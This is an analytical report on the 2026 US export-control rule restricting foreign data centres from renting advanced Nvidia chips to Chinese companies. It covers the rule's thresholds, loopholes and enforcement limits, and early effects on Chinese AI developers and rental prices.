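The rule covers chips that already needed a licence for China, including the H100, H200 and B200, and servers that contain them. The main threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, but the controls also cover chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance is high enough relative to their area. IFP notes that the H100 and H200 exceed the lower threshold almost tenfold.

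US export controls apply to chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan because they cover some foreign products made with American technology. Foreign products that contain only a small proportion of American parts are usually exempt. Morrison Foerster explains that the November rule removes this exemption, so a supplier cannot avoid the rule by building Nvidia chips into a foreign-made server.

The seller needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" that the data centre will serve Chinese customers on this scale. The same test applies to anyone who later re-exports the chips or transfers them within a country. Under US export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable. The government can infer knowledge when a seller deliberately avoids the facts, so a server maker cannot protect itself by not asking. The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires data centres and exporters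 to investigate who owns or controls their customers.

The rule covers customers headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group of more than 20 that includes China and Hong Kong. It also covers customers whose ultimate parent company is based in one of those places. It therefore covers ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary, which rents from Nscale, and Alibaba's subsidiary Apex. Renting through an intermediary makes no legal difference, because the rule applies to both direct and indirect access.

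BIS controls the shipment of a chip according to how the data centre will use it, but does not directly regulate the rental contract. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows BIS's earlier view of cloud computing without entirely overturning it.

Chips that are already in a data centre are harder to control this way, because nobody is shipping them. But US export law treats a change in how someone uses a chip abroad as a transfer, even if the chip stays in the same rack. If a Malaysian operator bought chips for local customers and later rents them to Alibaba, it needs a licence once the amount rented passes the threshold.

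Some shipments that were on their way when the rule took effect can still arrive until 21 December. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, ending on 17 February 2027, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

BIS will decide on applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial for Chinese companies that want to own the same chips abroad. On paper, an operator therefore has a better chance of getting a licence to rent B200s to ByteDance than ByteDance has of getting one to buy them. BIS has not committed to approving any particular share of applications.

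The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos a user sees. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. ByteDance could therefore keep using chips abroad to recommend TikTok videos, but the same chips can also train a language model. The operator would have to find out which its customer is doing. Network traffic is more useful for detecting that a customer is training a model than for determining what the model is for.

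### The extra licence for five countries

Sellers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them. The government considers buyers there more likely than normal to pass the chips on. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries to the list. American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

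The table shows how the two requirements apply to a new shipment of B200s. Oracle is American, Nscale is British and Aolani is Singaporean.

| Operator and site | Chinese customers above the threshold? | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, Malaysia | No | No, but the exporter must report the shipment |
| Oracle, Malaysia | Yes | Yes |
| Nscale, Norway | No | No |
| Nscale, Norway | Yes | Yes |
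| Aolani, Malaysia | No | Yes |
| Aolani, Malaysia | Yes | Yes |
| Any operator, United States | Yes | No |

Aolani also plans to install chips in the Philippines, which is not among the five countries. It would need a licence there only if it served Chinese customers above the threshold.

A separate part of the rule makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign manufacturers such as TSMC. If it works, Chinese companies will have fewer chips at home as well as fewer to rent.

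### What the threshold allows

BIS set the threshold at an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000, counting all the chips a data centre makes available to such customers. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so about 758 H100s reach the threshold. A B200 has a TPP of 36,000, so about 333 are enough, which is fewer than five racks of 72 chips.

An operator can supply 758 H200s instead, which have the same TPP but more memory, and serve more chatbot users with them.

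A Chinese developer can still train a capable model on that many chips. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, enough to repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about four months. The table applies the same calculation to other models.

| Training run | FLOP | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 116 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 127 days |
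| Alibaba's largest early Qwen3 model | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 185 days |
| The level that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under | 10²⁶ | 10.6 years |

These times are somewhat optimistic, because DeepSeek did not reach 40% utilisation. It used 2.788 million chip-hours, which would take 758 chips 153 days, or five months.

The threshold is high for a university laboratory or a start-up that adapts existing models. Renting 758 H100s at the mid-October price of $2.74 an hour costs about $18 million a year, more than many such customers could pay. With that many chips, a customer could train a model at the level of late 2024 or run many small experiments without anyone needing a licence. As developers find more efficient training methods, they will also be able to train better models on the same chips.

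The threshold is low for a company that wants to compete with the best American developers. INF Tech, a start-up little known outside China, was already using about seven times that amount. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days takes about 14,000 B200s, or 42 times the threshold, and ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia is 108 times the threshold. The threshold is also low for serving customers, since 758 H100s could handle only about three of the very heavy business users in ChinaTalk's estimate.

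BIS set a much stricter limit than Heim and Egan proposed in 2023. They wanted checks on customers whose training runs would need about 48,000 H100s for two months, 63 times the BIS limit of 758. Their threshold counted the total operations in a run, while BIS counts chips. Counting chips is easier for an operator, which may not know how long a customer's training will last, but it lets a customer run a small cluster indefinitely. Over a year, 758 H100s could complete nearly three training runs the size of DeepSeek-V3's.

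### What the rule leaves open

A developer could try to stay below the threshold at each of many data centres. The rule adds together the chips at "linked" sites, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Two Oracle data centres that share their work would probably count as one. Clusters that belong to competing operators would probably be counted separately, although BIS could argue that a customer links them by using both for the same training run.

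Renting 333 B200s from each of 42 independent operators would give a developer enough chips for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Slow connections between sites would make the chips nearly useless for ordinary pre-training, but the developer could use them for reinforcement learning and separate experiments. The method would not work for the whole country, because replacing the roughly 1 million H100e that Chinese companies rent would take more than 1,300 such sites.

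Much of the rule's effect also depends on whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster's summary refers to "companies". If BIS counts each customer separately, one large data centre could serve ten Chinese start-ups with 758 H100s each. The law firm expects the threshold and how BIS adds up chips to be among the main subjects of public comment.

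The largest gap is still inside the United States, where supplying a data centre is not an export. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can even build data centres there and use them from abroad. The United States also has far more data-centre capacity than South-East Asia.

The rentals may not all move to Texas, because American developers are already competing for the same chips and a Chinese company would be placing its most important work where the US government can most easily observe it or cut it off. An American cloud company might also refuse the business for political reasons. The Remote Access Security Act could close the gap by giving BIS power over remote use itself.

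Chips below the performance limits also remain available. For example, a foreign data centre could presumably rent out any number of RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards. But graphics cards usually have slower links to each other than Nvidia's best AI chips, which makes them less suitable for large training runs.

### Finding the real customer

Operators will often struggle to find out who uses their chips. Alibaba dealt with Megaspeed through a shell company even when it had no legal need to hide. The new rule gives Chinese customers a reason to use longer chains of companies, or to let someone else sign the contract and resell the computing power.

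Most of the Chinese sellers of smuggled chips whom journalists interviewed used shell companies abroad and several distributors, according to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). One seller reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s. Singapore arrested three people over servers worth $390 million. Hiding a rental is easier than hiding a shipment of that size, since no goods have to cross a border.

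A developer could also move its headquarters. The rule depends on where a company and its ultimate parent are based, so a firm with Chinese founders and a real head office in Singapore might not count as Chinese. BIS also asks exporters to look at indirect ownership and control, which would help expose a head office that exists only on paper.

Ownership is also a weak point elsewhere in the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension of its 2025 rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies until 10 January 2027. The licensing rule for rented chips has its own ownership test and applies during the suspension.

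BIS has few people to check compliance with the rule. In early 2025 it had only about a dozen export control officers abroad, one of whom covered South-East Asia and Australia. It may have added staff since, but the new rule also adds work, because BIS must now consider licences for shipments to five more countries. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) names enforcement capacity as one of the main doubts about the rule.

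More officers would solve only part of the problem. An inspector in Johor can count the chips in a building and confirm that nobody has smuggled them into China, but cannot tell from the count who is using them over the network. To find that out, BIS needs contracts, billing records and the cooperation of a foreign company. The Next Web wrote before the rule that it was unclear whether BIS could police cloud deals at all, since its powers were developed to control the movement of goods.

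BIS can still enforce the rule without catching every hidden customer. Large operators need a steady supply of new chips, and banks and suppliers have reason to avoid an operator that might lose that supply. The biggest clusters are also the hardest to hide. Enforcement will probably be strongest against rentals like ByteDance's planned 36,000 B200s, and weakest when a small neocloud rents a few hundred chips to a company with an unfamiliar name.

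### Objections and replies

Nvidia has long argued that export controls help foreign competitors take its markets. Before the rule, it warned that "America cannot afford to lose all of Asia next", as The Next Web reported. The argument is weak while chips are scarce but stronger over several years, because operators that cannot count on American chips have a reason to look for other suppliers.

American cloud companies may gain customers from the five-country requirement because they don't need the licence. A Malaysian operator needs one even if it has no Chinese customers, so it has to wait for the US government's decision before it can buy the same servers that Oracle or Microsoft can install nearby.

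Companies also object to how the US government makes such rules. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025), the American chipmakers' trade group, complained that the Biden administration had written the AI Diffusion Rule without formally consulting the industry, and called the rule "poorly calibrated". That rule was much broader, but the Trump administration also issued its own without first seeking public comments. BIS could reply that advance notice would have given Chinese companies time to sign contracts and operators time to stockpile chips.

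Complying with the rule creates new costs for operators. They have to trace who owns their customers and work out whether their sites count as linked, and some may have to separate the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. These costs are hard to weigh against the rule's benefit because, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026), BIS gave no estimate of how much computing the rule would affect.

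Governments in the five countries also have reason to object. Data centres bring them billions of dollars of investment, and renting chips to Chinese companies was lawful and the US government had knowingly allowed it for years. BIS is also threatening import restrictions, more licence requirements and a lower status in the US export control system for countries that tolerate evasion.

The case for singling out Malaysia and Indonesia is based partly on trade data. Nanos and colleagues found that servers in the two countries' trade records cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, typical of AI servers and far more than ordinary ones. They argue that a meaningful number of these machines ended up in China. There is much less public evidence about Brazil.

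Malaysia has required a permit to re-export American AI chips since July 2025, which addresses part of the US complaint about smuggling. The permit requirement does not restrict remote access, because the rented chips stay in Malaysia.

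## What happened after the rule took effect

If Chinese developers depended on chips abroad, losing access to them should delay new models. Within days of the licensing rule, Tencent said its next model would take longer, and unnamed sources said Moonshot's and Z.AI's models could be months late. These reported delays are mostly forecasts so far. Operators that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, so Chinese developers can probably still use many of the chips they rent.

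### The rush before the rule

Chinese companies tried to reserve Nvidia chips abroad before the US could stop them. Three people familiar with the matter described the effort to Reuters on 12 November, four days before BIS published the rule, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). The companies feared that a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would help the Remote Access Security Act through the Senate. A major Chinese cloud provider discussed whether to lock in capacity, and other companies contacted data-centre operators. Smaller AI developers considered doing the same.

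The rush is good evidence that these companies valued access, because they were willing to commit money when rents were already high. It probably gained them little, because any chips an operator had not yet received would soon need a licence, and a contract signed that week did not exempt the operator from the February deadline.

### What Tencent and Alibaba said

Tencent and Alibaba reported quarterly results within three days of the rule's publication, so their executives had to answer analysts' questions about it on the record.

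Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said training the next version of the company's Hunyuan model would now take longer. "It sets everyone back in China," he said, according to *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026). *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值 已通过国内供应链增加算力* (东方财富网, 2026) reported Lau as saying that the amount of advanced computing power available abroad had fallen, whether companies rented it or built their own.

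Lau did not say how long the delay would be, but Tencent's recent releases provide a baseline. *小微日活3000万*, by the Chinese commentator 卫夕指北 (2026), lists a preview of Hunyuan's third version in late April and a preview of the fourth on 28 August. The finished fourth version followed on 4 November. With the same four-month gap between previews, a preview of the fifth would arrive around the end of December.

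Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said he saw no effect on its cloud business, which mainly does inference. He also said that Tencent was leaving some prepaid computing contracts because of the recent changes, and that it might get some of the money back.

According to 卫夕指北, Tencent's free cash flow in the third quarter was minus 69.1 billion yuan, or plus 16.9 billion excluding prepayments. The company therefore prepaid about 86 billion yuan ($13 billion) in three months, mostly for computing power. Mitchell did not name the contracts, so it is unclear whether they include Tencent's lease from Oracle. Still, a company would be unlikely to give up computing power during a shortage if it expected to be able to use it. This is the strongest evidence from any Chinese company that the rule has already reduced access.

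Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, expected cloud revenue growth to slow from 53% in the latest quarter to between 30% and 45% next year, then return to 50% or more in 2028. He said it was "too early at this stage" to know how the rule would affect the company's Qwen models. Alibaba might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, according to 凤凰网's *AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来* (2026).

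The growth forecast is weaker evidence than it looks. Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026) reports that the target "remains" 30% to 45%, which would mean Alibaba set it before the rule. Other accounts say that Wu linked the figure to the rule. For example, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reports that he cited the new export controls and uncertainty about supplies.

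Alibaba kept its 2030 target of $100 billion in cloud revenue from outside customers. The investment bank Mizuho saw the rule as a delay that did not change the case for buying Alibaba's shares, and slightly raised its price target.

### What unnamed sources said about Moonshot and Z.AI

In the week the US announced the rule, Moonshot scrapped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. That sum would rent about 2,000 chips, either for one year at the October index price or for five years at the rate Tencent agreed with Oracle. Two thousand B200s are six times the rule's threshold and, at 40% utilisation, could repeat the training run for Moonshot's Kimi K2 in 19 days.

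The forecast that the time between Moonshot's major releases would double also comes from unnamed people, and applies only if the company loses all its overseas computing power. Its next major model, Kimi K4, would then arrive around the middle of 2027. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing K4's predecessor, K3.

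Moonshot is trying harder to rent computing capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, according to a Reuters report summarised in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). European operators would still need a US licence to supply it with capacity above the threshold.

Z.AI's delay began before the rule could have had much effect. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, so the model should have been nearly finished when the rule took effect on the 19th. Z.AI then moved its target to the end of 2026. One source expects a further delay, to early 2027 or later, and the rule is a better explanation for that one.

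On 23 November Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters. According to The Business Times, the company says a new design lets the model match others with 2 to 3 trillion. If so, better design could partly make up for a shortage of chips.

### How suppliers and prices reacted

Suppliers pulled back quickly. Nvidia told its partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a Financial Times report cited by 정. Nanos and colleagues credit the same news to the Korean outlet Chosun Biz. They add that Dell and Supermicro are reportedly holding back servers that customers in the region had already ordered, and that banks have paused lending to related projects.

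The reported halt affects operators in those four countries regardless of who their customers are. A long halt would therefore slow the growth of the whole region's computing power, including capacity that Chinese companies would never have rented.

DAMAC, a company from the United Arab Emirates, cancelled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia the day after the rule took effect. 정 reports that DAMAC had been supplying Alibaba with Nvidia computing infrastructure. Garcia Herrero expects Southeast Asian financiers to lose money too, because Chinese companies dominate the region's rental market (*ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, 2026).

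Asian operators began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The chief executive of Liquid Compute, which publishes an index of rental prices, said the operators were "trying to broker it into the US" (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*).

Liquid Compute's price for a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). EconoTimes gave a price of $10.85 for 28 November, but that figure must come from a different index, so the difference does not show that rents jumped after the rule. The B300 price EconoTimes reported had also just fallen by 5.7%, although the B200 price had risen by 4.7%.

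A 7% fall is small, but rents had been rising for months. One would expect this if some Chinese demand had disappeared while most existing contracts continued. It could also be ordinary variation, and Nvidia's limit on operators' Chinese business, reported on 3 November, may have contributed. A better test will come in February, when operators without licences have to stop supplying large Chinese customers. If Chinese companies then gave up most of the roughly 1 million H100e they rent, operators would have to find new customers for more than a quarter of the computing power outside the US and China.

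### Distillation as a rival explanation

At the same time, American developers were making distillation harder. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, which lets a developer copy good solutions to difficult problems without first building a model that can find them.

In September Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot, according to Constantin. OpenAI said that users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the American companies' safeguards had slowed Moonshot's work and that it had started distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. Another source partly blamed the safeguards for GLM-5.5's delay.

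The 23 million answers are valuable to Moonshot because they come from a better model. Moonshot would need little computing power to generate the same amount of text itself. If each answer contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 46 billion tokens, which 100 H100e could produce in about 24 days at ChinaTalk's rate of 0.8 million tokens an hour per H100e. But to find equally good answers itself, Moonshot would have to run far more reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of computing power.

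Tougher safeguards against distillation therefore make rented chips more valuable just as the rule restricts them. Suppose the safeguards alone would mean that each model takes Moonshot a third more computing, so the time between its releases would grow from six months to eight. If distillation continued but Moonshot lost a third of its chips, the time would grow to nine months. With both changes it would grow to twelve, and someone who saw only that figure could not tell how much each had contributed.

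The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* says the chip rule and the safeguards both threaten Chinese developers. This fits the evidence better than blaming either one alone.

### Why it is too early to separate the causes

By 5 December the rule had been in force for 16 days, so even a developer that lost every rented chip on the first day would have been only 16 days behind, compared with the usual six months between Moonshot's major releases. Developers also release models late for ordinary reasons, such as failed training runs or disappointing test results.

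DeepSeek could be a useful comparison because it was training its models in China in late 2025. If it still is, the rule should barely slow it. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, thinks DeepSeek may be better placed than other Chinese start-ups because of its efficient designs and its use of Huawei chips, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). The rule becomes a more likely explanation for delays if only the companies that rent heavily fall behind, and a less likely one if DeepSeek's next model is late too.

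Until then, much of the evidence is what people choose to tell investors and reporters. People close to Moonshot and Z.AI may exaggerate the harm, because the companies can blame a US rule for a late model and cite it when asking the government for more Chinese chips. Start-ups that need to raise money also have a reason to play down the harm.

Alibaba has an incentive to sound confident about Chinese chips because it has confidentially filed to list T-Head, its chip unit, on the stock market. Lau's admission that Tencent's next model will take longer is more credible because it was bad news for his shareholders.

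### How much lost computing power the delays imply

A release interval that doubles from six months to twelve implies that Moonshot would lose half its computing power, if each model takes a fixed amount of computing and nothing else affects the pace. Other assumptions give different answers:

- **Some work does not depend on chips.** If two of the six months go on tasks such as preparing data and safety tests, the other four months would have to grow to ten. Moonshot would then have only 40% of its computing power left.
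- **Extra computing power speeds up research less than proportionally.** By Greenblatt's formula, Moonshot's progress would halve only if its research compute fell to 21% of its former level.
- **Distillation safeguards cause part of the delay.** If they alone would lengthen the interval to eight months, the loss of chips has to explain only the increase from eight to twelve. Moonshot would then keep 8/12, or 67%.

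| Assumption | Implied loss of computing power |
|---|---|
| Computing power alone sets the pace | 50% |
| Two of the six months do not depend on chips | 60% |
| Greenblatt's formula | 79% |
| Safeguards alone would lengthen the interval to eight months | 33% |

The sources said "12 months or more", so each of these figures is a minimum under its own assumption. The range is wide, from a third to four fifths, but losing even a third would be serious for a single developer.

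The losses are relative to the computing power Moonshot would otherwise have had, including chips it planned to rent. If Kimi K4 needs twice as much computing power as K3, the interval would double even if Moonshot kept all its current chips and could add none. Moonshot's forecast therefore does not show that it rents half the chips it uses today.

Rented chips make up about 36% of Chinese companies' computing power by ChinaTalk's figures, or about 61% if only strong Nvidia chips count. If a six-month interval depended only on computing power, losing 36% of that power would lengthen it to 9.4 months, and losing 61% would lengthen it to 15.4. Moonshot's forecast of twelve months or more fits the 15.4-month figure better. That supports the view that rented chips matter more for training than their share of total computing power suggests, although one start-up's forecast is weak evidence about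 the whole country.

### Signs of replacement

Chinese companies are turning to Chinese chips, with more success in inference than in training. Mitchell said Tencent could run its efficient models well on a "surprisingly limited number" of them, and the company is adding more through Chinese suppliers. Tencent's income from renting chips to others grew by more than 30% in the third quarter, so it could also take back some of those chips, though they may not be suitable for training large models.

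Alibaba says it is already training its next Qwen model on its own chips. Ganglani quotes Wu as saying the current chips can already handle "ultra-large-scale" training, but Yicai Global reports that he expects them to do so fully by the first quarter of 2027. Alibaba's newest chip, the Zhenwu V900, is due to go on sale that quarter, and Wu expects T-Head's production to increase in 2027 and 2028.

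T-Head could not have replaced Alibaba's rented chips with the chips it had made by early 2026. ChinaTalk estimates T-Head's total output by then at 70,500 H100e. Megaspeed appears from its records to have bought nearly that much for Alibaba, about 63,000 H100e. Faster chips like the V900 will help, but mainly after 2026.

Z.AI has switched on part of a data centre that uses Chinese chips, and Constantin treats it as less exposed to the rule than Moonshot. Sources still predicted a longer delay for GLM-5.5. Sun thinks that Chinese chips can handle some inference but that training the most advanced models requires better processors.

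There is less evidence that smuggling is replacing rentals. Before the rule, traders had begun stockpiling restricted chips in China because buyers feared a crackdown, two people told Reuters. Stockpiling does not increase the number of chips in the country. EconoTimes cites a researcher who thinks smuggling peaked between late 2024 and mid-2025, and reports that prices for restricted chips in China have since risen.

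Nanos and colleagues estimate the suspicious trade visible in public statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026. That would buy some 220,000 chips at $50,000 each, a figure in line with the average server prices they found. This volume is hard to reconcile with a steep decline. But the statistics also include ordinary servers and do not show an increase after the rule.

Smuggled chips would be an expensive substitute for rented ones. At the October price in China of about $350,000 per B300, the $150 million Moonshot had planned to spend in Indonesia would buy about 430 chips, compared with the roughly 2,000 it could have rented. Smuggling may also become riskier, because the US plans to have 20 export control officers abroad by the end of 2026 and 65 a year later, if Congress approves the money.
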